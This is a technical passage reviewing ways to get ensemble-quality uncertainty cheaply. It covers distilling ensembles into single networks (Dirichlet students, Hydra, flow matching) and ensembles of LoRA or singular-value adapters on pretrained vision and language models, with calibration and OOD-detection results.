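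*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) creates ensemble members from a trained network without fine-tuning. It randomly perturbs a hidden layer, then uses least squares to adjust the next layer so that its outputs on calibration data stay as close as possible to the originals. Different perturbations produce members that agree on familiar inputs but can disagree elsewhere. The method builds in this behaviour, which users want from an ensemble under shift, whereas MIMO and Masksembles rely on training to produce it. In simulated robot dynamics and on CIFAR-10, Quint reports a good balance between accuracy on familiar data and detection of unfamiliar data, with much less computation than a deep ensemble.

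How well these networks detect shifted inputs also depends on how disagreement between members is measured. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained Masksembles, Packed-Ensembles and four other methods and applied six uncertainty measures to the same predictions. In a test of telling corrupted photographs of ships from ordinary ones, mutual information had an average AUROC of 0.825 across the six methods. A measure based on the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class averaged 0.856.

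## Training one network to reproduce an ensemble's predictions

Distillation avoids having to make members differ inside one network. The user trains an ordinary ensemble, called the teacher, then trains a single network, called the student, to reproduce its predictions. The user can then discard the ensemble. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised the method in 2015, building on work from 2006.

In the plain version, the student's target for each training input is the ensemble's averaged prediction p̄. The student's own prediction q minimises

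L = (1/N) Σᵢ KL(p̄(xᵢ) || q(xᵢ))

Researchers often add a loss on the true labels. They may also divide the teacher's and student's logits by a temperature above 1 during training, because probabilities very close to 0 and 1 are hard to match.

Averaging discards the disagreement between members. Suppose two members both give class A a probability of 0.5. For another input, one member gives it 1.0 and the other 0.0. The average is 0.5 both times, so the student has the same target, but the mutual information is zero in the first case and 0.693 nats in the second. Training the student on each member's prediction in turn doesn't help, because

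(1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ || q) = KL(p̄ || q) + MI

and the mutual information does not depend on the student. Both losses therefore have the same best q.

This doesn't necessarily harm calibration, which depends only on the averaged prediction. A student that matched p̄ on every input, including corrupted ones, would have exactly the ensemble's accuracy, ECE and NLL. But a user couldn't tell from its output whether a confidence of 0.5 came from noise in the data or from disagreement among the ensemble's members.

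### Predicting a distribution over predictions

To keep the disagreement, Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, had the student predict a Dirichlet distribution over the members' probability vectors. The student's outputs are positive numbers α₁, …, α_K, one per class, with sum α₀. Training treats each member's prediction πᵢₘ for input xᵢ as a sample from this distribution and maximises its likelihood:

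L = −(1/(NM)) Σᵢ Σₘ ln Dir(πᵢₘ; α(xᵢ))

ln Dir(π; α) = ln Γ(α₀) − Σ_c ln Γ(α_c) + Σ_c (α_c − 1) ln π_c

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The student's predicted probability for class c is α_c/α₀, and α₀ determines how tightly the distribution concentrates around that average. The mutual information follows directly from the outputs:

MI = H(α/α₀) − Σ_c (α_c/α₀) [ψ(α₀ + 1) − ψ(α_c + 1)]

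where ψ is the derivative of ln Γ. With two classes, α = (50, 50) and α = (0.1, 0.1) both predict 0.5. The first describes members that all lie near 0.5 and gives a mutual information of 0.005. The second describes members near the two extremes and gives 0.558. One forward pass therefore distinguishes the two cases that plain distillation confuses.

Malinin and colleagues distilled ensembles of 100 networks. They also tried adding images from another dataset, labelled only with the ensemble's predictions. These are the ECEs on ordinary test images:

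| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.022 | 0.093 | 0.183 |
| Plain distillation | 0.026 | 0.082 | 0.148 |
| Plain, with extra images | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.149 |
| Dirichlet student | 0.010 | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Dirichlet, with extra images | 0.022 | 0.056 | 0.072 |
| Ensemble of 100 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.038 |

The Dirichlet student is clearly better calibrated than the plain one when both train on the original images. But on CIFAR-100, adding the extra images helped the plain student more than switching to a Dirichlet output did, so the training inputs can matter more than the form of the output.

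The Dirichlet student was also better at detecting OOD inputs than the plain student or a single network. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and LSUN photographs as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was 0.756 for one network, 0.738 for the plain student, 0.838 for the Dirichlet student and 0.884 for the ensemble. Extra images raised the Dirichlet student's score to 0.865.

A Dirichlet can't describe every pattern of disagreement among ensemble members. Malinin and colleagues found that their student was more uncertain than the ensemble on OOD images. They suggest that the members' predictions may form several clusters or a crescent, which a Dirichlet can cover only by spreading too widely. This hardly affects the ranking of inputs, but it prevents the student from fully matching the ensemble's calibration.

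The loss also works poorly with many classes. It depends on the logarithm of every probability, so a change from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ for an irrelevant class affects it more than a change from 0.9 to 0.5 for the likely one. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales, 2021) showed that the unlikely classes produce the larger gradients. Summarising the members' predictions as a single Dirichlet and then training the student to match it removed the problem on ImageNet and on a translation task with 40,000 classes.

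*Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) replaces the Dirichlet with a lower and an upper probability for each class. Its student detected OOD inputs at least as well as several earlier students and ensembles, but the paper defers matching the ensemble's calibration to future work.

### Hydra: one head per member

Tran, Veeling and colleagues (2020), in *Hydra*, make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Their student has a shared body and M output heads, and head m copies member m:

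L = (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ(x) || qₘ(x))

Hydra first fits a single head to the ensemble's averaged prediction, then makes M copies of that head and trains each copy to match a different ensemble member. Heads trained on the same labels without a teacher become nearly identical, whereas Hydra gives each head its own target. The method is unrelated to Hydra Ensembles, which consist of pruned transformers.

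However, the heads can differ only as much as their targets do. Tran and colleagues distilled 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into Hydra, using a copy of the last block of layers as each head. On ordinary test images, Hydra's mutual information was 0.0074, compared with 0.1055 for the ensemble and 0.0280 for a Dirichlet student. Hydra's NLL of 0.318 was still better than that of plain distillation (0.360) and the Dirichlet student (0.439), but worse than the ensemble's (0.239).

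As the images were shifted sideways by increasing amounts, Hydra stayed closest to the ensemble in accuracy, Brier score and NLL. The Dirichlet student matched the ensemble's mutual information more closely, with an average gap of 0.133 compared with 0.165 for Hydra. On rotated digits, Hydra had the smaller gap, at 0.053 compared with 0.294. The comparison did not include ECE.

### Members agree on the data the student trains on

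Ensemble members usually classify almost all their training images correctly and with high confidence, so the student's targets contain little disagreement. In *Functional Ensemble Distillation*, Penso, Achituve and Fetaya (2022) found that two members of a CIFAR-100 ensemble predicted the same class on 97.5% of the training images but only 72.0% of the test images. In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching*, Park, Nam and colleagues (2025) found that the variance between members' predictions in their CIFAR-10 experiments was 0.0018 on training images, 0.0436 on held-out images and 0.1436 on images from a related dataset.

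Plain distillation has the same problem. Averaged predictions near 1 on clean photographs give the student no information about how far the ensemble's confidence should fall on foggy ones, so the student has to extrapolate, as an ordinary network does.

Malinin and colleagues saw the effect in a small two-dimensional problem with three spiral-shaped classes. The student's epistemic uncertainty was correct near the data, but it was low in some distant regions where the ensemble's was high. Training the student on an added ring of distant points, with the ensemble's predictions as targets, fixed this. A ring can surround two-dimensional data, but no comparable set of images covers every way a photograph can change.

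### Training on inputs that make members disagree

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, alter each training image so that the members' predictions spread apart. They pick one member at random and draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class. They then compute the direction in which a small change to the image most increases the weighted sum of that member's probabilities:

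x̃ = x + η ∇ₓ(w · p(x)) / ‖∇ₓ(w · p(x))‖

where w holds the random weights and η is a small step size. All members predict on the altered image x̃, and the student learns from those predictions. It continues to learn the true label from the original image.

Changing an image in a chosen direction moves the ensemble members' predictions differently, which reveals their disagreement. Random noise of a similar size hardly affects the predictions, because the network is insensitive to most directions in the space of images. The method trains the student to match both the ensemble's predictions and how those predictions respond to small changes in the input.

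The student was a BatchEnsemble with four members, each of which copied one of four separate networks. The networks were a 32-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a Wide ResNet 28-10 for CIFAR-100. The next table gives averages over 15 kinds of corruption and five severities.

| | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C NLL | CIFAR-10-C ECE | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C NLL | CIFAR-100-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
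| BatchEnsemble, no teacher | 70.4% | 1.723 | 0.204 | 52.4% | 2.953 | 0.255 |
| Distilled on ordinary images | 72.7% | 1.485 | 0.196 | 53.0% | 2.585 | 0.216 |
| Distilled with random noise | 72.7% | 1.487 | 0.194 | 52.8% | 2.654 | 0.218 |
| Distilled on disagreement-seeking images | 70.5% | 1.406 | 0.178 | 53.9% | 2.109 | 0.104 |
| Ensemble of four (teacher) | 73.5% | 1.036 | 0.093 | 53.9% | 2.091 | 0.096 |

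On CIFAR-100-C, distillation on ordinary images closed about a quarter of the gap in ECE between BatchEnsemble and the teacher. Distillation on the altered images closed 95% of it, even though the student never trained on fog, blur or any of the other test corruptions. This is strong evidence that the training inputs had limited the student's calibration more than its shared weights had.

The method was much less successful on CIFAR-10-C, where it closed less than a quarter of the gap and lowered accuracy by two percentage points compared with ordinary distillation. The student had 0.47 million weights, compared with 36.6 million on CIFAR-100. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't improve a student beyond its capacity, but the two experiments used different data, so we can't tell from them whether the student's size caused the weaker result.

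None of these corrupted-image scores include temperature scaling. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, the altered training inputs lowered BatchEnsemble's ECE from 0.094 to 0.023 before temperature scaling, but only from 0.027 to 0.026 after it. Some of the improvement under corruption may likewise be a general reduction in overconfidence that temperature scaling would also have produced. On ordinary images, the altered inputs still improved NLL after scaling, from 0.755 to 0.674, compared with 0.661 for the teacher.

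An input is not useful just because the ensemble members disagree on it. When Nam and colleagues instead altered the images to make the members wrong, the CIFAR-10 student had a worse NLL than with no alteration (0.194 against 0.188, after temperature scaling). A student can also pick up its teacher's calibration error. In a single run with a three-member MIMO student, the altered images raised the ECE from 0.027 to 0.037, close to the teacher's 0.036.

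A follow-up, *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2022), trains a student with several subnetworks in a similar way and then averages their weights into one network. The finished student takes no more compute to run than a single network.

### Matching members as whole functions

A Dirichlet describes the members' predictions for each input separately, so it doesn't show whether a member that gives one prediction a low probability also gives another a low probability. Penso and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that makes two uncertain detections close together. The chance that something is there depends on whether the two detections are likely to be wrong at the same time.

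Their student receives random noise along with the image. Each noise value, applied to every image, defines one complete function and so acts as one member. During training, Penso and colleagues take a batch of images and join each member's predictions for the whole batch into one long vector. They do the same for several noise values of the student, and then minimise a distance between the two sets of vectors:

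MMD² = (1/M²) Σᵢⱼ [k(pᵢ, pⱼ) + k(qᵢ, qⱼ) − 2k(pᵢ, qⱼ)]

where pᵢ and qⱼ are the vectors from the ensemble and the student, and k measures how similar two vectors are. The loss is small when the student's functions are as similar to the ensemble's as the functions in each set are to one another. No noise value has to copy a particular member.

Training the student on blends of two training images, a technique called mixup, exposes it to more disagreement among the ensemble's members. Members of the CIFAR-100 ensemble agreed on 88.6% of the blends, less often than on the training images but still much more often than on test images. Blending lowered the student's ECE on ordinary test images from 0.096 to 0.021 and raised its accuracy from 68.3% to 74.6%. The student's functions still agreed more often than the ensemble's members (88% against 72%).

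Park, Nam and colleagues use a different generator. One trained network turns the image into features, and a small second network turns random noise into a set of logits that a member might plausibly have produced. If z₀ is the noise and z₁ a real member's logits, the small network u learns the direction from one to the other at points along the line between them:

L = E ‖u(t, zₜ, x) − (z₁ − z₀)‖², with zₜ = t z₁ + (1 − t) z₀

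The full loss also weights the values of t differently. To draw a new member, the user starts from fresh noise and follows the learned directions in a few steps. This technique, called flow matching, can represent distributions shaped like clusters or crescents as well as simple spreads.

Park, Nam and colleagues compared several students trained to reproduce one CIFAR-10 ensemble, using three other photo datasets with the same classes. The last column gives the AUROC for detecting house numbers.

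| | CIFAR-10.1 ECE | CIFAR-10.2 ECE | STL ECE | House numbers AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.100 | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.893 |
| Plain distillation | 0.048 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.912 |
| Dirichlet student | 0.064 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.895 |
| Noise-input student | 0.028 | 0.076 | 0.064 | 0.932 |
| Flow matching | 0.034 | 0.076 | 0.074 | 0.934 |
| Ensemble (teacher) | 0.020 | 0.066 | 0.055 | 0.935 |

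All four students are better calibrated than the single network under these shifts, and the two that generate sets of predictions come close to the ensemble. The paper says flow matching has the best ECE by wide margins, but the noise-input student of Penso and colleagues equals or beats it on all three datasets, though flow matching has better accuracy and NLL. Plain distillation does better than the Dirichlet student here, which is consistent with the point that calibration depends only on the average prediction. But that ranking is uncertain because plain distillation's ECE varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of 0.025 to 0.036.

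Park, Nam and colleagues also varied the training inputs to increase disagreement among the teacher's members. Flow matching improved with each increase, while the Dirichlet and noise-input students got worse beyond a certain point. A student can learn to produce varied predictions without reproducing the ensemble's pattern of disagreement.

### Distilling ensembles of pretrained language models

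Park, Nam and colleagues applied flow matching to LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 6.7 billion weights, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The teacher averages predictions over many sets of fine-tuned weights. The student adds a network of 1.6 million weights to a single model.

| ECE | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned model | 0.246 | 0.094 | 0.111 |
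| Plain distillation | 0.218 | 0.057 | 0.102 |
| Flow matching | 0.142 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Teacher | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.032 |

Flow matching closes between two thirds and four fifths of the gap, at almost no extra cost per prediction.

The results are less consistent when the student is also a smaller language model. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distilled four fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa into the smaller DistilRoBERTa. The student predicts an average function and a few patterns of variation, then generates ensemble members by weighting those patterns randomly. It had a lower ECE than Hydra on all three tasks. Compared with the teacher, its ECE was lower on one task (0.097 against 0.177) and about twice as high on the other two (0.107 against 0.048, and 0.160 against 0.091). On the task where its ECE was lower than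 the teacher's, its accuracy was also lower (67% against 75%), so it did not simply copy the teacher.

*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared plain and Dirichlet students for text classification. Both nearly matched their teachers, and the Dirichlet students gave more balanced improvements in calibration and generalisation. *Dist2ill* (Zhao, Tsang and colleagues, 2025) distils a model's answers from repeated reasoning about the same question, so that one pass yields a confidence. This substantially improved ECE and NLL, although it replaces repeated sampling rather than an ensemble of separately trained models.

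*Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) uses distillation to build an ensemble instead of replacing one. The method trains up to nine small draft models on three separate parts of the data and uses their disagreement to estimate the large model's uncertainty. A version that needs less compute adds random noise to a single draft model.

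The scores for LLaMA-2 and DistilRoBERTa come from ordinary test sets, so they don't measure calibration under shift. When a student language model acts as an agent over many steps, its early mistakes lead it into situations the teacher would rarely have met, and a confidence estimate fitted to the teacher is likely to be too optimistic there. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers have barely tested whether calibration carries over to smaller agents.

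### What distillation saves

A plain or Dirichlet student needs one network's memory and one forward pass per prediction, the least of any method here. Students that keep separate members need more. With 50 heads, Hydra used 14 times the weights and nearly seven times the arithmetic of one CIFAR-10 network, but only 13% of the ensemble's arithmetic. Penso and colleagues drew 120 predictions from their student in 0.020 seconds, compared with 4.075 seconds for the 120 separate networks. With flow matching, the large network runs once per image, in 1.4 milliseconds, and the small one can process 256 samples in parallel in another 0.1 milliseconds.

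Distilling five networks into a student of the same size takes about six training runs, plus the teacher's predictions on every input the student learns from. If the inputs are fixed, as with a prepared set of blended images, those predictions can be computed once and stored. Images designed to make the ensemble members disagree change at every step, so all the members must remain available throughout training, and each step needs an extra gradient calculation. The added computation is worthwhile for a model that will answer millions of queries. When a pretrained model is too large to train several times, an ensemble teacher is practical only if its members take little compute to produce, as adapters can.

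## Ensembles of adapters on one pretrained model

Most users of large networks now fine-tune a pretrained model instead of training from random weights. The model has already learned general features from a very large dataset, and users continue training it on their own, much smaller one. This creates two problems for ensembles. LLaMA-2-7B takes up about 13 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so 16 fine-tuned copies would need over 200 gigabytes. The copies also start from the same weights, so they lack the separate random starts that account for much of the difference between members of a deep ensemble. Often only the new output layer for the task's classes starts out random.

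Adapters solve the storage problem by keeping the pretrained weights frozen and training only a small set of extra weights for each member. Papers on adapters usually compare these ensembles with several fully fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model, which they call a deep or explicit ensemble. "Full ensemble" is a clearer name because the members share a starting point.

### A low-rank adapter for each member

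Hu and colleagues introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA) in 2021. It leaves a pretrained weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a k × d matrix, then B is k × r and A is r × d. The rank r is small, often between 4 and 64. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, while its adapter with r = 8 has 8 × (768 + 768) = 12,288.

*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) gives each ensemble member its own low-rank matrices B and A for the four weight matrices in every attention layer of a transformer, along with its own output layer. B starts at zero, so all members begin with the pretrained network's features. A starts with random values that differ between members and determine how each B first changes. BatchEnsemble, by contrast, multiplies the shared weights elementwise by a rank-one matrix for each member and trains the shared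 weights too.

Each member adds 666,724 weights to a vision transformer with 87 million weights, for a task with 100 classes. Sixteen members add 10.7 million, or about 12%.

Mühlematter and colleagues tested the method on photographs, skin lesions, animal and plant species, recorded sounds and film reviews. These are the ECEs on ordinary test data, as percentages:

| Data | Members | One model, fully fine-tuned | One model with LoRA | Full ensemble | LoRA-Ensemble |
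|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 16 | 14.5 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 16 | 13.9 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 3.7 |
| Species (iNaturalist) | 4 | 29.3 | 9.6 | 19.9 | 4.5 |
| Sounds (ESC-50) | 8 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 8 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 3.8 |

LoRA-Ensemble is better calibrated than the full ensemble on all five datasets. It is also more accurate on CIFAR-100 (82.5% against 79.8%) and skin lesions (88.0% against 85.8%), and at most half a percentage point less accurate on the other three. The lesion results may overstate how well every method performs, because the researchers split the data by image without keeping photographs of the same lesion together.

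Much of the improvement on images comes from LoRA itself. A single LoRA model has a lower ECE than the full ensemble on all three image datasets. Mühlematter and colleagues suggest that having few trainable weights limits overconfidence. In support of this, raising the rank of a single model from 8 to 128 increased its ECE on CIFAR-100 from 1.4% to 8.0%. The rank-128 model had almost as many trainable weights as the whole LoRA-Ensemble but was less accurate (77.0%), so the ensemble's advantage doesn't come from its extra weights alone.

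On CIFAR-100, ensembling LoRA models made calibration worse. The single LoRA model was already well calibrated. Averaging the members' predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points but could not raise confidence above the members' average, so the ensemble was underconfident. A temperature of 0.8 reduced its ECE to 1.8%. The best temperatures tested reduced ECE to 1.9% for the full ensemble and 2.9% for the fully fine-tuned single model, so temperature scaling removes most of the differences in calibration. With each model at its best temperature, LoRA-Ensemble still had a lower NLL (0.557) than one LoRA model (0.680) or the full ensemble (0.718).

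The method worked less well in an 18-layer ResNet, a convolutional network. On CIFAR-100, LoRA-Ensemble had an accuracy of 78.4% and an ECE of 4.8%, about the same as a single network (78.0% and 4.6%). A deep ensemble reached 81.6% and 4.1%.

### Whether the adapters produce different members

Mühlematter and colleagues compared the members' predictions and weights on the lesion data. LoRA members disagreed on more test images than fully fine-tuned copies, although single models of the two kinds were about equally accurate. The weights of the fully fine-tuned copies stayed close to the pretrained weights and therefore to each other. Adding noise to the pretrained weights before fine-tuning didn't improve the ensemble of fully fine-tuned copies.

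They also varied the size of the random starting values in A. A 12-fold increase reduced the average correlation between the members' adapters from 0.994 to 0.816 and improved the NLL from 0.405 to 0.345. A further increase made the adapters much less alike but hardly changed the NLL. Larger values in A also make each update to B change the network more, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

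Unfreezing the pretrained weights raised LoRA-Ensemble's ECE on iNaturalist from 4.5% to 24.9% and cut its accuracy from 49.3% to 44.0%. Mühlematter and colleagues suspect that the members collapse into one network, as they can in BatchEnsemble. However, a single LoRA model deteriorated nearly as much when unfrozen, with its ECE rising from 9.6% to 27.1%, so most of the damage seems to come from ordinary overfitting. Ensembling still improved accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.6 when the weights were frozen, so the members can't have collapsed completely.

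### Sharing directions and changing their strengths

Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, use even smaller adapters. Their method starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as

W = U S Vᵀ = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

The columns vᵢ of V are orthogonal input directions, and the columns uᵢ of U are the matching output directions. The matrix maps each vᵢ to uᵢ scaled by the singular value σᵢ, which is on the diagonal of S. The method freezes U and V, and each ensemble member trains its own singular values, biases and output layer.

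For example, W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] maps (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. A member that changes the 3 to 4 has the matrix [[2.5, 1.5], [1.5, 2.5]], which maps (1, 1) to (4, 4) and also leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Changing the singular values can rescale the output for (1, 1) but cannot change its direction.

This restriction makes sense only if pretraining has already produced useful directions. Turkoglu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with three sets of starting weights. The singular value ensemble did worst of all the methods with random weights, but best, ahead of the full ensemble, with weights from DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on images without labels.

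To make the members differ, the method initializes each one by multiplying every pretrained singular value by 1 + ε, where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.005. All members train on the same batches, and the loss is the average of their losses.

A 768 × 768 matrix needs 768 singular values and 768 biases per member, an eighth of the size of the LoRA adapter above. If the method changes all six large matrices in each transformer layer of width d, the extra weights for M members, as a share of the original model, are

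(M − 1) × 15d / (12d²) = 5(M − 1) / (4d)

Eight members with d = 768 therefore add about 1%. Sixteen members add about 0.2% to LLaMA-2-7B, which has no biases in these layers. These figures exclude the output layers and the memory needed to store U and V. For the six matrices, U and V contain 18d² numbers, compared with 12d² in the original weights.

### Results on four image datasets

Turkoglu and colleagues fine-tuned small DINO and DINOv2 transformers on flowers, CIFAR-100, textures and pet breeds. Each ensemble had four members. The table gives accuracy and ECE as percentages.

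| | Flowers accuracy | Flowers ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | Textures accuracy | Textures ECE | Pets accuracy | Pets ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 86.3 | 3.9 | 82.1 | 6.2 | 60.2 | 11.6 | 81.4 | 8.6 |
| One model, tuned singular values | 91.8 | 1.8 | 82.6 | 1.1 | 78.4 | 8.2 | 87.2 | 1.9 |
| Dropout | 76.6 | 4.4 | 78.6 | 5.3 | 53.1 | 9.2 | 25.9 | 6.1 |
| BatchEnsemble | 91.7 | 2.2 | 82.9 | 2.9 | 67.2 | 8.1 | 70.5 | 48.7 |
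| Full ensemble | 91.5 | 0.9 | 85.4 | 3.9 | 65.4 | 7.6 | 89.2 | 13.3 |
| LoRA-Ensemble | 94.6 | 1.1 | 88.2 | 1.1 | 78.4 | 6.6 | 86.1 | 9.0 |
| Singular value ensemble | 95.4 | 1.0 | 85.6 | 2.1 | 79.5 | 6.3 | 90.1 | 2.2 |

The singular value ensemble is the most accurate on the three datasets with 1,020 to 3,680 training images. LoRA-Ensemble is clearly better on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000. The greater flexibility of low-rank adapters may help with that much data.

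Dropout at a rate of only 0.05 reduced accuracy on all four tasks. Short fine-tuning may give a pretrained network too little time to adapt to missing units. On the pets data, training lasted only about 200 steps of 16 images each, less than one pass through the training set, and dropout reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 25.9%.

BatchEnsemble's ECE of 48.7% on the pets data must come mainly from underconfidence, because a model that is right 70.5% of the time can be overconfident by at most 29.5 percentage points. The full ensemble was right 89.2% of the time, so its ECE of 13.3% must also include some underconfidence. Both methods used a tenth of the singular value ensemble's learning rate, so the pets results mostly show how fast each method learns. A temperature below 1 could probably correct much of the calibration error.

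### How much ensembling adds

Comparing the ensemble with a single model with tuned singular values separates the effect of ensembling from that of training fewer weights. The next table shows the change from an ordinary fine-tuned model to one with a single set of tuned singular values, and the further change from that model to an ensemble. Negative numbers are improvements, and ECE changes are in percentage points. The ARC-Easy results are for LLaMA-2-7B.

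| Data | Members | ECE, tuning | ECE, ensembling | NLL, tuning | NLL, ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 4 | −2.1 | −0.8 | −0.23 | −0.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | −5.1 | +1.0 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Textures | 4 | −3.4 | −1.9 | −0.74 | −0.08 |
| Pets | 4 | −6.7 | +0.3 | −0.21 | −0.10 |
| Film reviews | 8 | −2.4 | −1.2 | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| ARC-Easy | 16 | −1.3 | −8.3 | −0.49 | −0.34 |

On CIFAR-100 and pets, all of the improvement in ECE comes from tuning the singular values, and ensembling makes ECE slightly worse. Ensembling contributes between a quarter and just over a third of the improvement on flowers, textures and film reviews, and 86% on ARC-Easy.

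The effect of ensembling on calibration depends on how overconfident the single model is. On ARC-Easy, a single model with tuned singular values had an ECE of 12.1%, and ensembles of 2, 4, 8 and 16 members reduced this to 8.5%, 5.8%, 5.2% and 3.8%. On CIFAR-100, the single tuned model had an ECE of only 1.1%, and ensembling raised it to 2.1%. The single model's accuracy was 82.6%, so its average confidence was at most 83.7%. If the ensemble's members were similar to this model, the ensemble's average confidence would also be at most 83.7%. That is at least 1.9 points below the ensemble's accuracy of 85.6%, so underconfidence would account for most of its ECE.

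On ARC-Easy, an ensemble of five LoRA adapters had an ECE of 9.0%, and a full ensemble of three had 9.9%. Turkoglu and colleagues took these figures from earlier papers. The fairest comparison is with their four-member ensemble, which still had a lower ECE, at 5.8%.

Ensembling improves the NLL on every task, but averaging may not be the only cause. When predictions are reasonably calibrated, averaging lowers the NLL below the members' own average by roughly the mutual information, since both measure how far the members lie from their mean. On CIFAR-100 test images, the full ensemble fits this pattern, with a mutual information of 0.110 and an NLL 0.15 lower than one model's. The singular value ensemble has a mutual information of just 0.007, but its NLL is 0.10 lower than the single tuned model's, a reduction about 14 times as large. Its members must therefore be individually better than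 the single tuned model, for reasons that remain unclear.

A test on the flowers data gave similarly puzzling results. Without noise in the starting values, the four members stayed identical, with an accuracy of 90.8% and an NLL of 0.379. Noise of 0.1% raised accuracy to 94.6%, lowered the NLL to 0.203, and gave a mutual information of 0.039. Noise of 10% made the members disagree much more, but accuracy fell to 76.3%.

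### Corrupted images and unfamiliar classes

Both studies tested their methods on CIFAR-100-C with 19 kinds of corruption. Mühlematter and colleagues' curves show that LoRA-Ensemble was more accurate and better calibrated than the methods they compared it with, and that its ECE was fairly low even at high severity. In the later study, the singular value ensemble matched the accuracy of other single-model approximations. It was better calibrated than the full ensemble, especially at high severity, and its NLL was similar to LoRA-Ensemble's under strong corruption.

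Some of this advantage may come from underconfidence on clean images, as it probably did on ImageNet-R. The singular value ensemble had a higher ECE than LoRA-Ensemble on clean CIFAR-100 images, so its better calibration under heavy corruption doesn't necessarily mean it responds better to shift.

To test OOD detection, both groups trained on CIFAR-100 and used the averaged prediction's confidence to detect CIFAR-10 images. In Turkoglu and colleagues' test, the AUROC was 0.750 for dropout, 0.766 for one model, 0.776 for one model with tuned singular values, 0.792 for the full ensemble, 0.816 for the singular value ensemble and 0.828 for LoRA-Ensemble. Most of the singular value ensemble's gain over one model therefore came from ensembling, although ensembling had worsened calibration on the same training data.

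In Mühlematter and colleagues' test on house numbers, a single LoRA model scored 0.859 and LoRA-Ensemble scored 0.899. The full ensemble scored 0.748, slightly below a single fully fine-tuned model (0.764). Fine-tuning all the weights may discard pretrained features that would help a model recognise unfamiliar images. The models' pretraining data may also include objects like those in the "unfamiliar" images, which makes these tests unusual.

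### Bayesian methods with one adapter

Other methods train one adapter and treat part of it as random. Laplace-LoRA (Yang et al., 2024) first fine-tunes an adapter normally. It then places a Gaussian distribution over the adapter weights, centered on their trained values and narrow in directions where small changes would raise the loss sharply. BLoB (2024) learns a mean and a variance for each entry of A during fine-tuning and keeps B fixed at prediction time.

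Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, randomise only which parts of the adapter are active. An adapter of rank r is a sum of r simple matrices, each made from one column bⱼ of B and one row aⱼ of A. Their method, DALorRA, switches these on and off:

W = W₀ + Σⱼ zⱼ bⱼ aⱼ, with each zⱼ equal to 1 with probability qⱼ and 0 otherwise

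Training fits the probabilities qⱼ together with A and B, using a smooth approximation to the mask, as in concrete dropout. A penalty keeps the probabilities near a chosen prior value. At rank 8, the method added only 520 trainable parameters to an adapter with about 4.5 million. It averages each prediction over ten random masks. Dropping a fixed number of components at random did worse than using learned probabilities, and the best number to drop varied between tasks.

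Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested it on other multiple-choice questions. The ARC questions also cover school science, and the chemistry and physics questions are at college level. The table gives ECE as a percentage.

| | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 9.8 | 14.5 | 10.8 | 32.5 | 38.4 |
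| Dropout | 9.8 | 13.6 | 9.3 | 30.9 | 33.1 |
| Ensemble | 8.2 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 18.9 | 26.8 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 8.9 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 14.5 | 13.2 |
| BLoB | 3.4 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| DALorRA | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 14.6 | 15.5 |

The ensemble improves on a single adapter on all five tests, but BLoB and DALorRA are better calibrated than the ensemble on every one. Dropout hardly helps on the college questions. On the image benchmarks, by contrast, separately trained networks usually did best under shift. A likely reason for the difference is that the ensemble averages adapters that are all overconfident, whereas BLoB and DALorRA also restrain confidence during training. The comparison includes no model with temperature scaling, which might provide part of the same benefit.

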